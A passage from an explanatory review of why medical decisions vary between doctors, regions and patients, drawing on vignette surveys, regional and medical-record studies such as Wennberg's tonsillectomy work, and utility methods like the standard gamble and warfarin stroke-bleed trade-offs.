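The doctors first chose based on the clinical picture alone. They then saw the result of a genetic test on the cyst fluid and could change their minds.

| Patient | Chose surgery before the test | Test result | Chose surgery after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, cyst in the tail | 46% | High-risk mutation | 95% |
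| Man, cyst in the head | 18% | No high-risk mutation | 7% |
| Man, cyst in the uncinate process (part of the head) | 42% | High-risk mutation | 84% |
| Woman, cyst in the body | 34% | No high-risk mutation | 19% |

Before the test, two doctors picked at random made the same choice 56.6% of the time. That may sound like fair agreement, but with only two options people often agree by luck. Kappa is a measure that subtracts the luck:

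κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the agreement observed and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when everyone always agrees and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. The doctors chose surgery in 181 of their 520 initial decisions, or 34.8%, and surveillance in the other 65.2%. Doctors choosing at random in those proportions would agree 0.348² + 0.652² = 54.6% of the time, so

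κ = (0.566 − 0.546) / (1 − 0.546) ≈ 0.044

After the test, raw agreement rose to 79.5% and kappa to 0.590.

Kappa can be low even when most doctors agree. If nine doctors in ten chose surveillance for every patient, two doctors picked at random would agree 82% of the time, but chance agreement would also be 82% and kappa would be zero. Kappa rises above zero only when doctors as a group treat some patients differently from others. For the two patients without a mutation, raw agreement rose from 63% to 78%, yet kappa calculated on those two alone is about 0.03 both before and after. Much of the jump to 0.590 therefore comes from the design, in which two patients got a bad result and two a good one. The rise in raw agreement is less dramatic but easier to interpret.

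The doctors may have disagreed about the facts, since published risk calculators put the first patient's chance of advanced disease anywhere from 7% to 37%. But agreement after a test doesn't show that they did, because a strong enough test will produce agreement even among doctors who differ only in their values. If all 130 had put the risk at 30% but had treatment thresholds ranging from 15% to 60%, they would have disagreed about whether to operate. A high-risk mutation raises the probability of advanced disease to about 90%, which is above all of those thresholds, so every doctor would now operate even though their values had not changed.

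A reassuring result is less decisive, because about 15% of patients without a high-risk mutation have advanced disease. For the last patient, 25 of the 130 doctors still wanted to operate. That isn't obviously a mistake, since the patient had about a 15% chance of advanced disease and about a 5% chance of dying from the operation. Remy and colleagues did not set out to measure whether patients would do better, so the study cannot show who was right.

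### A dying patient who answers only when asked

In *Variation in Decision Making for a Critically Ill Patient with End-Stage Cancer* (Barnato, Hsu and colleagues, 2007), 27 doctors from one institution each examined an actor playing a man with advanced cancer whose oxygen was falling dangerously. Another actor played his wife. The patient wanted relief from breathlessness and did not want intensive care or a breathing tube. Eight doctors still sent him to intensive care, and one of them put in a tube. Of the 19 who kept him out of intensive care, 13 began palliative care. *Physicians' decision-making roles for an acutely unstable critically and terminally ill patient* (Uy, White and colleagues, 2013) analysed a larger run of the simulation, with 98 doctors at three American centres. Thirty-eight sent him to intensive care and nine decided to intubate.

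Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that fewer than half of the doctors followed the patient's wishes, apparently referring to this simulation. In the larger study, however, about six in ten doctors kept him out of intensive care and nine in ten never intubated him. Their statement does fit the pilot if following his wishes means both keeping him out of intensive care and starting palliative care, which 13 of the 27 doctors did.

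The doctors also did not all have the same facts. The actors stated the patient's wishes if asked but volunteered nothing, and they went along with any doctor who simply announced a plan. In the larger study, 82% of the doctors asked about intubation, but only 36% explored what else mattered to the patient. Some of those who overrode his wishes may not have known them, so part of the disagreement may have come from differences in what the doctors knew. But they could have asked, and a doctor who thinks the patient's wishes should decide the treatment has more reason to ask.

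In the pilot, the odds of admitting the patient were about 12 times as high for specialists in intensive care and emergency medicine as for general hospital doctors. The pilot had only 27 doctors, so the size of that gap is very uncertain. The larger study found no characteristic of the doctors that predicted how they shared the decision with the patient.

### Changing one detail at a time

A factorial survey gives clinicians a series of cases that differ in a few chosen details, so researchers can estimate how much each detail affects their judgements. Nurek, Musbahi and colleagues used one in *Factors influencing UK arthroplasty surgeons' decision‐making* (2025) to study the choice between replacing a whole arthritic knee and replacing only its inner side. They varied five features: age, obesity, site of pain, severe illness elsewhere, and damage to the anterior cruciate ligament, which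 stabilises the joint. Each feature had two possible values, and combining them in every way produced 32 patients. 83 British surgeons judged all 32 on a scale from −5 (definitely total replacement) to +5 (definitely partial). Every patient was active and had no preference between the operations.

In seven of the 32 cases, more than 80% of the surgeons favoured the partial operation. But in 13 cases no option attracted more than 55% of them, and in three of those 13 no option reached half. A damaged ligament had the strongest influence, moving the average rating 1.93 points towards total replacement. The next strongest was the surgeon's own practice. Surgeons who did relatively many partial replacements rated the partial operation 1.26 points higher than those who did few, a bigger effect than the patient's age (0.57) or severe illness (0.46).

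Nurek and colleagues attribute this to training, experience and habit. It could also reflect differences in skill. They cite evidence that surgeons who do partial replacements often get better results from them than surgeons who do them rarely. A surgeon with little practice may be right to recommend the total operation, at least if he is the one who will hold the saw. (He could also refer the patient to someone else, but the survey did not offer that.)

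Skill matters less in the Swedish experiment by Roczniewska, Augustsson and colleagues (2025), *Relative importance and interactions of factors influencing low-value care provision*. They told 593 primary care doctors that new guidelines advised against an unnamed practice for a patient and recommended doing nothing instead. Each doctor read six scenarios and rated how likely they were to provide the practice anyway, from 0% to 100%. The average was about 27%.

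| Change in the scenario | Effect on the stated likelihood |
|---|---|
| The patient strongly requests the practice | +14 points |
| The doctor has a favourable view of it | +13 points |
| It costs the health centre little | +11 points |
| It takes the doctor little time | +6 points |
| The evidence against it is convincing | −7 points |

The researchers assigned the doctor's view of the practice as part of the scenario, so the 13 points measure how doctors respond when told to imagine that they think well of it. A request from the patient changed their ratings about twice as much as convincing evidence did. Doctors who worried more about missing a serious illness also gave higher ratings. About 23% of the variation in ratings was between doctors, meaning that some were more willing than others to provide the practice regardless of the scenario.

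A patient's request raised the likelihood by 29 points when the practice was quick, but made no difference when it was time-consuming. Respect for autonomy alone doesn't explain this, because a doctor who cared only about the patient's wishes would have responded in both cases. The doctors may have been protecting time for other patients, which would be a reason of justice, or they may have found it easier to say yes than to argue, and the ratings are consistent with both explanations.

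### Cowboys and comforters

Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019), in *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, used doctors' answers to vignettes to study why Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, spends almost twice as much per person in some regions as in others. The answers came from 598 cardiologists (a 61.5% response rate) and 967 primary care doctors (72.5%). In a separate survey, 2,882 Medicare patients said what care they would want. The main analysis is limited to the 74 regions with enough respondents of each kind, which leaves 985 doctors and 1,516 patients.

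Two of the vignettes describe men with the most severe class of heart failure, which causes symptoms even at rest. Patient B is 75 and patient C is 85. Both already take the maximum medication, and neither is a candidate for a procedure to reopen his arteries. Up to half of such patients die within a year. The guidelines of the time recommended discussing palliative care and advised against the more aggressive options. But only 29% of cardiologists would usually discuss palliative care with patient B, and 62% would usually recommend an implanted defibrillator.

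Cutler and colleagues call a doctor a "cowboy" if they would recommend at least one intensive treatment for both patients most of the time, and a "comforter" if they would usually discuss palliative care with both. Primary care doctors saw only patient C, so their label depends on one case. About a quarter of the cardiologists and a quarter of the primary care doctors were cowboys. Comforters made up 27% of the cardiologists and 44% of the primary care doctors, and a few doctors were both. In a third vignette, doctors said how soon a patient with a stable condition should come back. For stable angina, the guidelines allowed 4 to 12 months, but 21% of cardiologists wanted to see the patient sooner.

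The shares of cowboys and comforters among a region's doctors explained 36% of the variation between regions in spending on patients' last two years of life. Adding the frequency of follow-up visits raised this to 62%. A region with 15 percentage points more cowboys spent about 12% more. Patients' preferences alone explained 20%, and adding them to the doctors' answers raised the total only from 62% to 66%. Although 73% of patients wanted a heart test even if their doctor thought it unnecessary, regional differences in patients' preferences matched differences in spending much less closely than the doctors' answers did.

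Cutler and colleagues then estimated that end-of-life spending in these regions would fall by 35%, and total Medicare spending by up to 12%, if there were no cowboys, every doctor were a comforter and all of them followed the guidelines on follow-up visits. Their claim that 35% of end-of-life spending is associated with beliefs that clinical evidence does not support comes from this estimate. They describe the calculation as conjectural, and it assumes that the correlation across regions is causal. NBER's *Regional Variation in Health Care* (2014), which summarizes an earlier draft, gave 36% for end-of-life spending but 17% for total spending.

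They attribute most of the pattern to beliefs about how well treatments work. Their questionnaire asked doctors about payment, practice type, fear of lawsuits and pressure from colleagues. Doctors in solo or two-person practices were more often cowboys, but all these factors together explained at most 16% of the differences between doctors. They call the rest "beliefs". The survey did not ask doctors how likely they thought a defibrillator was to help patient B, so the rest could also include values.

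The defibrillator result is probably mostly about beliefs. Medicare would not pay for a defibrillator in a patient like B, because for the average patient the risks outweigh the benefits. Among 560,392 heart attack patients, those in regions with more cowboys cost more to treat but were no more likely to survive the year. A doctor who knew all this and still recommended the device would need unusual values. Silence about palliative care is harder to explain by beliefs, because a doctor can know that a patient is dying and still think it cruel to say so, or put the conversation off because it is painful.

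### Do doctors do what they say?

In a vignette no patient can die, no family is waiting and no one is billed, so doctors may not answer the way they would act in practice. Cutler and colleagues respond that earlier research found that doctors' stated readiness to order tests predicted how often people in their area had their coronary arteries imaged. In their own study, doctors' answers also tracked regional spending, even though the regions in the main analysis had on average only about six cardiologists and eight primary care doctors in the survey. Research on patients who move between regions also linked spending to the local share of cowboy cardiologists, which makes it less likely that the pattern arose only because sicker populations made local doctors more aggressive.

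These findings are regional averages. The researchers were not allowed to match each doctor's answers to that doctor's billing records, so the study does not show that an individual doctor whose answers fit the "cowboy" category treats patients that way.

The knee surgeons' answers matched their practice less closely. They preferred a partial replacement in 57% of judgments, but for the median surgeon it made up only 23% of real knee replacements. Nurek and colleagues suspect that the gap reflects incentives, constraints and training that the vignettes left out. Some of it must come from the invented patients, whose damage was mainly on the inner side of the knee, where a partial replacement makes sense. But across Britain about half of patients with knee arthritis are eligible for a partial replacement, and only about one in ten knee replacements is partial, so the choice of patients probably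 doesn't explain the whole gap.

*The ICUPASS Study* asked 84 intensive care staff in the English West Midlands how likely they were to admit each of ten patients. The ratings varied widely, with a median of 5 out of 10, and the middle half spanned six points. When the researchers asked the staff to imagine unlimited resources, the median fell to 3. It is hard to see why a surplus of beds would make anyone less willing to admit a patient, so some respondents may have misunderstood the question.

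Vignettes therefore show that doctors differ, and which details sway them, more reliably than they show how often doctors give a particular treatment. Low response rates add to the uncertainty. Only 16% of the invited knee surgeons completed even the first set of cases.

### Can a vignette separate values from beliefs?

One way to separate them is to ask doctors for probability estimates as well as decisions. *Surgeon Perception of Risk and Benefit in the Decision to Operate* did this with 767 American surgeons and four emergencies in which the best treatment was uncertain, including appendicitis and a blocked bowel. The surgeons' estimates of the chances of recovery and serious complications, with and without surgery, ranged from 4% or less to 100%. Differences in these estimates explained 39% of the variation in decisions to operate. The other 61% also includes the effects of habit, incentives,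 inconsistency and anything the four estimates failed to capture, so it can't be used as a measure of values.

Shoulder surgeons show the same pattern more starkly. In *Substantial Variation in Decision Making to Perform Subacromial Decompression Surgery*, surgeons who would operate for a common kind of shoulder pain estimated the chance of benefit at 70–79%, depending on the patient, while those who would not operate estimated it at 15–29%. Their estimates of the chance of harm differed much less. If the surgeons gave sincere estimates, they mainly disagree about whether the operation works, and better trials could reduce that disagreement.

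These reported beliefs may not be entirely sincere, however. A surgeon who has decided to operate has a reason to report that operating will help, and a survey that asks about the decision and the expected benefit at the same time cannot show which came first. Values may also shape beliefs. Sacks, Dawes and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,769 surgeons for *The Association Between Risk Aversion of Surgeons and Their Clinical Decision-Making* and found that the more risk-averse were less likely to recommend an operation. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how likely each surgeon thought complications and recovery were. But the more risk-averse surgeons expected more complications in the same patients, and their caution may be the reason, so risk aversion may still have influenced their recommendations by changing what they expected.

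A stricter experiment would state the odds in the vignette, check that doctors accepted them, and see who still disagreed. Researchers can also write dilemmas that set one ethical principle against another. A panel of 25 physicians answered cases of this kind for VALUEPRISM, a test of AI models' values. Neither method deals with random inconsistency, which researchers could check only by giving the same doctor the same case twice, with no new information in between. The knee surgeons saw each of their 32 patients once, so some of the disagreement in the nearly even cases may have come from surgeons who would have answered differently the following week.

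## Medical records: how practice varies between doctors and regions

Medical records show what doctors did for real patients, and they cover far more cases than any vignette survey. But the patients differ, and much of the progress in this research has come from better ways of adjusting for those differences.

### Tonsils in England and Vermont

The first well-known study of this variation was *The incidence of tonsillectomy in school children* (1938), in which the English physician J. Alison Glover counted operations on pupils at public elementary schools. Goodman (2019) reproduces the figures in *The Impact of Regional Health Services Research on Health and Health Care*. The total for England and Wales rose from 42,004 in 1919 to 110,239 in 1931, then fell to 73,259 by 1934. It seems unlikely that children's throats changed that fast. Rates also varied between towns, from 5.7 operations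 per 100 children in Blyth to 3.1 in Oxford, 2.2 in London and 1.0 in Cambridge.

Glover attributed this to differences in medical opinion, according to *The impact of new evidence on regional variation in paediatric tonsillectomy* (van Munster, Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues, 2020). Some local officials already suspected this. In a report covering 1932, the Medical Officer of Health for Acton, in west London, noted that neighbouring areas differed most in how many children were said to need their tonsils out, and blamed the differing views of the people who inspected the children.

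An American survey from the same period suggests how loose those views were. *Indications for tonsillectomy stratified by the level of evidence* recounts that 61% of 1,000 New York schoolchildren had already lost their tonsils. Doctors examined the other 390 or so and picked some for surgery. Colleagues then examined the children who had been passed as healthy, and the process was repeated once more. After three rounds, only 65 children had not been picked. The doctors must have picked about 45% of the children in each round on average, including many whom a colleague had just passed. They seem to have been choosing the worse half of each group rather than applying a fixed standard.

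In the early 1970s John Wennberg, the physician who later founded the Dartmouth Atlas Project, was directing a federal health programme in Vermont. In *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery*, Wennberg and Gittelsohn (1973) compared neighbouring communities' use of care, grouping towns into 13 areas by the hospital that residents used most. According to *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care* (Bronner and Goodman, 2022), the two researchers had expected to find places with too little care. Instead they found large differences in surgery, hospital admissions and spending, although the state's population was fairly uniform.

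Tonsillectomy rates again varied the most. *Doctor Wennberg's Uncertainty Principle* (Dentzer, 1991) reports that 7% of children in Middlebury had their tonsils removed before they were 16, compared with 65% in Morrisville. Wennberg's children went to school in Waterbury, where the figure was 20%. *Braveheart* (Mahar) reports that if the family had lived about 100 yards further north, the children would have been in the Stowe school system, where it was 70%.

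Interviews across Vermont found no sign that people in some towns were asking for operations that people elsewhere refused. Five doctors performed Morrisville's tonsillectomies, and none knew their practice was unusual. When Wennberg's team showed them the figures, the doctors read the medical literature and decided to operate less. They had probably been acting on mistaken beliefs, because if they had operated out of greater concern about sore throats than their colleagues had, they would have had little reason to change their minds.

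### Unwarranted variation

Wennberg called variation "unwarranted" when it is not explained by illness, evidence or patients' preferences. *Unwarranted variations in healthcare delivery* (Wennberg, 2002) divides care into three categories, because each has its own causes of variation and its own remedy.

| Category | Example | Variation | The right rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective care: proven benefit, no serious trade-off | Beta blockers after a heart attack | From under 40% to 83% of ideal candidates, by region | Virtually everyone eligible |
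| Preference-sensitive care: two or more acceptable options | Coronary bypass surgery | More than twice as common in New Haven as in Boston | Whatever informed patients would choose |
| Supply-sensitive care: frequency depends on local capacity | Specialist visits in the last six months of life | From under 4 to 23 per person, by region | Nobody knows |

Boston and New Haven had well-matched populations and nearly the same overall rate of operations. New Haven's residents were more likely to have bypass surgery or a hysterectomy, while Boston's were more likely to have a hip replaced or a neck artery cleared. This pattern is hard to explain by differences in sickness or in a general preference for surgery.

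Supply-sensitive care can vary between regions without any difference in doctors' opinions, because it depends on capacity. Doctors tend to fill their appointment books, so if a region has twice as many cardiologists for the same number of patients, each patient comes back about twice as often. An empty hospital bed also makes it easier to admit someone. Wennberg observes that doctors find this hard to believe, because they can't see the region's capacity from the consulting room. Medicare spending per person varied more than twofold between American regions even after adjustment for age, sex, race, illness and prices, and people in the expensive regions did not live longer.

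There is little sign that research has reduced variation in tonsillectomy rates. Van Munster and colleagues reviewed 21 studies from 12 countries and found no evidence that better-defined reasons for operating had reduced variation, although only the earliest studies reported differences of more than tenfold. In England in 2005–2010, the highest local rate was still about seven times the lowest. Such ratios can exaggerate the variation because they depend on the two most extreme places. In another English comparison, leaving out the highest and lowest rates reduced a sixfold range to 2.9-fold.

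Better evidence may also have changed what doctors and parents have to decide. A 1984 trial enrolled 91 children with severe recurrent throat infections, for example at least seven in the past year. Goodman reports that surgery reduced their sore throats by about 1.2 a year over three years. Some parents would accept an operation for that benefit and others wouldn't, so tonsillectomy now looks like preference-sensitive care for these children. But a sevenfold gap in tonsillectomy rates between English districts would be warranted only if parents' preferences or children's throat problems differed about as much, and nobody has shown that they do.

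Researchers call variation in medical practice "unwarranted" when it remains after they account for age, recorded illness and similar factors. If the records miss some illness or omit patients' preferences, as billing records do, the remaining variation will include legitimate differences.

### Patients who move

In *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, the economists Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams (2016) separated the effects of place from differences between patients, including those that records don't capture, by following Medicare patients who moved from one region to another. A person who moves keeps the same arthritis, habits and attitude to doctors but lives in a different place.

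Finkelstein and colleagues attributed 40–50% of the regional variation in how much care patients use to the patients' health and preferences, and the rest to the place. Suppose, as an invented example, that patients use $8,000 of care a year in one region and $12,000 in another. Someone who moved from the first region to the second would still use $8,000 if the gap came entirely from the patients, and $12,000 if it came entirely from the place. Under the estimated split, their use would rise to between $10,000 and $10,400.

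The method assumes that people do not move just when changes in their health would have brought their spending closer to the new region's level anyway. If they did, their spending should start to shift in that direction before the move, but Finkelstein and colleagues found no such shift.

They found that patients account for nearly half of the variation, which reduces Wennberg's "unwarranted" share. The patients' share combines preferences with health, so it does not measure how much patients' values matter. The place's share combines hospital beds, equipment, payment, and local doctors' beliefs and values, among other things. Supply can also depend on demand. *Regional variation in prescription drug spending*, a Swedish study that also uses people who move, points out that a region may have many doctors because its population has long needed them.

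### Whoever is on duty

In an emergency department, patients usually see whichever doctor is free. If this assignment is close to random, doctors in the same department see similar patients over time, and lasting differences in how they practice must come mostly from the doctors or their working conditions.

In *Opioid-Prescribing Patterns of Emergency Physicians and Risk of Long-Term Use*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied about 378,000 Medicare patients who had not received an opioid in the previous six months. They compared the highest-prescribing quarter of doctors in each hospital with the lowest-prescribing quarter. The high prescribers gave opioids to 24.1% of their patients and the low prescribers to 7.3%. Over the next year, 1.51% of the high prescribers' patients became long-term users, against 1.16% of the low prescribers'. For every 1,000 patients who happened to get a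 high prescriber rather than a low one, about 168 more left with an opioid and three or four more became long-term users.

The added risk is small for any one patient, and some of the 168 were presumably in less pain. A doctor who knew these numbers could either prescribe freely or refuse. But an emergency doctor rarely sees a patient again and may never learn that the prescription was the first of many, so some of these doctors probably hadn't weighed the risk.

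Hospital admission rates vary similarly. In *Variation in Emergency Department Physician Admitting Practices and Subsequent Mortality* (2025), Coussens and Ly examined about 2.1 million visits to 105 emergency departments run by the US veterans' health system. Doctors at the 10th percentile of admission rates admitted about a third of patients with chest pain, while those at the 90th admitted more than half. The patients of doctors who admitted more had not been sicker beforehand. More of the people these doctors admitted went home within 24 hours (31% against 25%), and their patients were no less likely to die. Most of the extra admissions therefore probably did not prevent deaths, though a night in hospital may have had other benefits, such as reassurance.

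Differences in intensive care are larger. They are also harder to interpret, because patients are not randomly assigned. Quill, Ratcliffe and colleagues studied 269,002 patients in 153 units in *Variation in Decisions to Forgo Life-Sustaining Therapies in US ICUs* (2014). After they adjusted for differences between patients and units, the probability of a decision to withhold or withdraw life support still varied about sixfold. Turgeon, Lauzier and colleagues studied 720 people with severe brain injuries in Canada in *Mortality associated with withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (2011). They found that 70% of deaths followed a withdrawal of life support, with the share ranging from 45% to 87% across six hospitals.

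Families in different places may want different things. If the decisions followed their wishes, a supporter of the dissensus rule could welcome the variation, but neither study could check whether they did. The Canadian figures raise a further problem. A patient whose ventilator is switched off on the second day will die whether or not the prognosis was right, so a unit that is too pessimistic cannot discover its error from records of these deaths.

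### Separating skill from preference

A doctor's high rate of diagnosis or treatment can be a badly misleading guide to the doctor's threshold, and so to the doctor's values, as Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) show in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*. They analysed more than four million chest X-rays in the veterans' health system, where patients were assigned to radiologists more or less by chance. A radiologist at the 10th percentile diagnosed pneumonia in 8.9% of patients, and one at the 90th in 12.3%.

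Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. They counted a miss when a patient whom the radiologist had cleared turned out to have pneumonia within about ten days. If radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in caution, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would miss fewer cases, so some radiologists must be worse at reading X-rays.

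The records do not show directly which positive diagnoses were wrong, but random assignment helps. It gives every radiologist about the same share of patients who really have pneumonia. If S is the number who have it, D the number diagnosed and M the number missed, then

False alarms = D + M − S

Take two invented radiologists who each read 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them from patients with pneumonia. One diagnoses 110 patients and misses 10, so 20 of the diagnoses are false alarms. The other diagnoses 180 and misses 20, which means 100 false alarms. The second looks more cautious and does worse on both counts. (In practice nobody knows S exactly, so Chan and colleagues had to estimate a range for it and add a model of how radiologists decide.)

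In that model, radiologists regard a missed case as worse than a false alarm. A radiologist who finds the images hard to read should therefore diagnose pneumonia more readily, because many of the patients they are unsure about will be ill. This means two radiologists with the same values will behave differently if one is less skilled. Chan and colleagues estimate that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnosis. They also find that training would do more good than a uniform rule about when to diagnose. Such a rule could force less skilled radiologists to clear more patients, some of whom would have pneumonia.

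### Is the variation noise?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue in *Noise* (2021) that scatter of this kind is a form of error. They define noise as unwanted variability in judgements that ought to be the same. Bias is an average error in one direction. The two add up:

Mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the right admission rate for a group of similar patients is 20%, and three doctors admit 10%, 20% and 30%. Their average is correct, so they show no bias as a group, but the first doctor is sending home people who need a bed and the third is admitting people who don't. These mistakes affect different patients, so they don't cancel out, and neither would be visible in the hospital's overall rate.

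Noise can also be measured without knowing the right answer, by checking how much the answers differ. Kahneman and colleagues divide it into three parts. Some doctors are more inclined to admit patients than others across the board, some react unusually to particular kinds of patient, and the same doctor may decide differently on another day. As a result, whether a patient is admitted can depend on which doctor they happen to see and when.

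For *Pediatric Emergency Care Variation*, Sartori, Watsjold and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 emergency paediatricians at a children's hospital in Philadelphia whose admission rates for asthma attacks differed substantially, even after adjustment for how ill the children were. When asked about recent cases, the doctors described weighing factors that no severity score includes, such as how confident the parents were, what an experienced respiratory therapist thought and how the child was changing over the visit. Sartori and colleagues call this adaptive expertise, the ability to depart from routine when a case requires it. They argue that it should produce variation, and that aggregate data can make good judgement look like deviance.

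The doctors then saw an anonymous chart of the whole group's rates. Several who had just explained their reasons for departing from routine said they wanted to be near the average. One had spoken on the phone to junior colleagues who were in tears over their figures.

Sartori and colleagues are right that the average is a poor target. If the correct admission rate in the example above were 10%, only the first doctor would be right. Moving all three to 20% would lower the mean squared error from about 167 to 100, but it would make the best doctor worse. Small samples also make recorded rates unreliable. A doctor whose true admission rate is 25% and who sees 20 children could easily record a rate anywhere from about 6% to 44% by chance. With 400 children, the range narrows to roughly 21% to 29%.

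Their argument explains less well why doctors' rates differ. If all the doctors see children from the same pool and adapt equally well, the adaptations should largely average out, leaving similar rates. A confident mother, for example, makes it safer to send a child home whichever doctor is on duty. Lasting differences could still be legitimate if some doctors work more nights or at a site with fewer staff. Several of those interviewed objected that the chart ignored such things. If such things don't explain the differences, doctors are responding differently to similar children.

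The interviews also suggest why practice might vary between doctors. Several doctors had, as one put it, "learned to fear teenagers with asthma" after seeing some deteriorate suddenly. The same doctor gave steroids more freely because the children who came back seemed to be the ones who had gone without. Doctors who look only at the children who return never see how many others did well without steroids, and a colleague who happened to see different patients would have learned a different lesson. Other influences had little to do with the child. A doctor near the end of a shift might reassess a child early and send them home, and decisions at night were quicker and based on less information. Kahneman and colleagues would count much of this variation as noise, though the doctors experienced it as judgement.

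The definition of noise in *Noise* includes the word "unwanted", so it cannot by itself settle whether variation between doctors is bad. Patients who want different things should get different care, but that gives two doctors no reason to treat the same patient differently. Doctors' own values may also deserve some room, but a woman with chest pain gains nothing from a disagreement between doctors if she does not know that the one in the next bay would have sent her home. Most of the variation in these studies is of this kind, and for the patients concerned it is closer to a lottery than to useful pluralism.

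Variation between doctors has also been useful for research. Barnett and colleagues could estimate the harm from opioids only because doctors disagreed about when to prescribe them, and Wennberg's maps led to trials that might otherwise never have happened. Goodman treats variation as a tool for understanding health care and says that the goal is not necessarily to reduce it. Disagreement is worth studying for this reason while nobody knows the answer, but that is a poor reason to let it continue once the answer is known.

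### Motives

Medical records show that doctors practice differently, but they give much less evidence of why. A doctor who prescribes a lot of opioids may hate to see people in pain, underestimate the risk of addiction, want to avoid an argument or be in a hurry, and the prescription looks the same in each case. Even what Chan and colleagues call preference includes anything other than skill that changes a radiologist's threshold for making a diagnosis. That could be fear of a lawsuit or a false belief about the harm of antibiotics, as well as a considered view about how bad it is to miss a case.

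Accounts of why doctors performed tonsillectomies differ. *'A Wicked Operation'?* (Dwyer-Hemmings, 2018) reports that British surgeons before the National Health Service often earned a fee for each operation, and some grew rich. Many also believed that infected tonsils spread disease through the body, but the paper gives more weight to money, institutions and the national concern with children's health. Wennberg and his colleagues considered greed as an explanation in Vermont and concluded that most of the doctors who operated at high rates sincerely thought they were helping. Wennberg recalled that one Morrisville doctor was glad to be doing fewer tonsillectomies because so many gall bladders needed attention. Historians and researchers had to read what doctors wrote or talk to them, because counts of operations could not have distinguished sincere surgeons from greedy ones.

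Billing data also leave out most of what doctors and patients discuss. They show that a man had his prostate removed, but usually not whether his surgeon told him he could wait, or what he would have chosen if he had known. Two regions with the same rate of surgery might therefore differ greatly in how often patients got the care they wanted.

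## Studies comparing what patients and clinicians want

To find out whether patients get the care they want, researchers have to ask them. Asking which treatment they would prefer works poorly, because the answer mixes what they expect a treatment to do with how much they care about the result. Researchers usually try to separately measure how much patients care about the result.

### Putting a number on an outcome

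Yu and colleagues describe four of these methods, including rating scales, time trade-offs and discrete choice experiments. On a rating scale, a person scores an outcome, say from 1 to 10, with death at one end and perfect health at the other. This is quick but leaves out risk, which most medical decisions involve. In a time trade-off, the person says how much lifespan they would give up to be in good health. Someone who regards ten years with a condition as equal to nine years without it gives the condition a utility of 0.9. In a discrete choice experiment, people make a series of choices between options, and researchers calculate the utilities from the pattern of answers.

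The standard gamble brings in risk directly. Suppose that Frank has an enlarged prostate, which gets him out of bed several times a night. An interviewer offers him an imaginary choice. He can live with the symptoms for certain, or take a gamble that gives him full health for the same number of years with probability p and kills him at once with probability 1 − p. At p = 80% he refuses, and at 99% he accepts. The interviewer keeps changing p until Frank cannot choose, which happens at 95%. With full health set at 1 and death at 0, the gamble is then worth

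0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

so Frank's utility for living with the symptoms is also 0.95. The interviewer repeats the exercise for the main side effect of surgery, and then interviews a second man, George.

| Outcome | Frank | George |
|---|---|---|
| Living with the urinary symptoms | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| No urinary symptoms, but sexual dysfunction | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Say that surgery always cures the symptoms and causes sexual dysfunction in 30% of men (an invented figure). The expected utility of surgery is

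Frank: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.97 = 0.991

George: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.970

Frank should have the operation, because it scores 0.991 for him and waiting scores 0.95. George should wait, because the operation scores 0.970 for him and waiting scores 0.98. A urologist who gave both men the same advice would be wrong about one of them, even if she knew the evidence well.

If a clinic could offer only one of the two options, it could not choose fairly just by adding up the men's utilities, because the total depends on the scale used for each man. Compared with waiting, surgery raises Frank's utility by 0.041 and lowers George's by 0.01, so the total favours surgery. But setting death at 0 and full health at 1 for both men is a convention, and adding their utilities on that scale assumes that the distance between the two matters equally to each of them. If we multiplied all of George's utilities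 by 10, he would still make the same choices, but his loss would be 0.1 and the total would favour waiting. We therefore cannot tell from his choices which scale is right. Giving everyone the same scale may be a fair way to treat people as equals, but that is a moral decision, and we cannot justify it from the interviews.

### Strokes and bleeds

Atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, makes strokes more likely. The blood thinner warfarin prevents many of these strokes but sometimes causes severe bleeding. For *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation* (2001), Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues interviewed 63 Canadian doctors who treated atrial fibrillation and 61 patients whose heart disease put them at high risk of developing it.

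All participants were told that, without treatment, 12 patients in 100 would have a stroke within two years and 3 would have a severe bleed. In one scenario, warfarin raised the number of severe bleeds to 5. The interviewer varied the number of strokes it prevented, alternating between high and low values, to find the smallest benefit that would justify the drug. In another scenario, warfarin prevented 8 strokes and the interviewer varied the number of bleeds.

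| | Patients | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes that warfarin must prevent per 100 people (average) | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Would accept warfarin to prevent just one stroke per 100 | 74% | 38% |
| Extra bleeds acceptable per 100 to prevent 8 strokes (average) | 17.4 | 10.3 |

Since both groups were given the same odds, much of the gap probably comes from values. Answers also varied widely within each group. The number of strokes that warfarin had to prevent ranged from 1 to 6 among doctors and from 1 to 11 among patients, and the acceptable number of extra bleeds ranged from 1 to 22 in both groups. Because the doctors were judging the same treatment with the same stated risks, their disagreement is better evidence of differing values than most vignette studies can offer.

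However, the two groups were making slightly different decisions, since patients said what they would take and doctors said what they would recommend. A doctor may feel more responsible for a bleed her prescription caused than for a stroke she failed to prevent. The patients had experienced neither a bleed nor a stroke. In a commentary published with the study, Tom Fahey, a primary care researcher, pointed out that people who have bled on warfarin report a lower quality of life.

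### Misreading patients

Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Patients' preferences matter*, use the term "preference misdiagnosis" for a doctor's mistake about what a patient would choose if fully informed. Their example is Susan, a 78-year-old with heart failure and breast cancer, whose surgeon insists on removing the breast. Afterwards she learns from a friend of the same age that the friend chose hormone therapy instead, because she expected to die of something else first. Susan realises that she would have done the same. The hospital would have held an inquiry if it had removed a healthy woman's breast by mistake, but nobody investigates Susan's operation because nobody else knows that anything went wrong.

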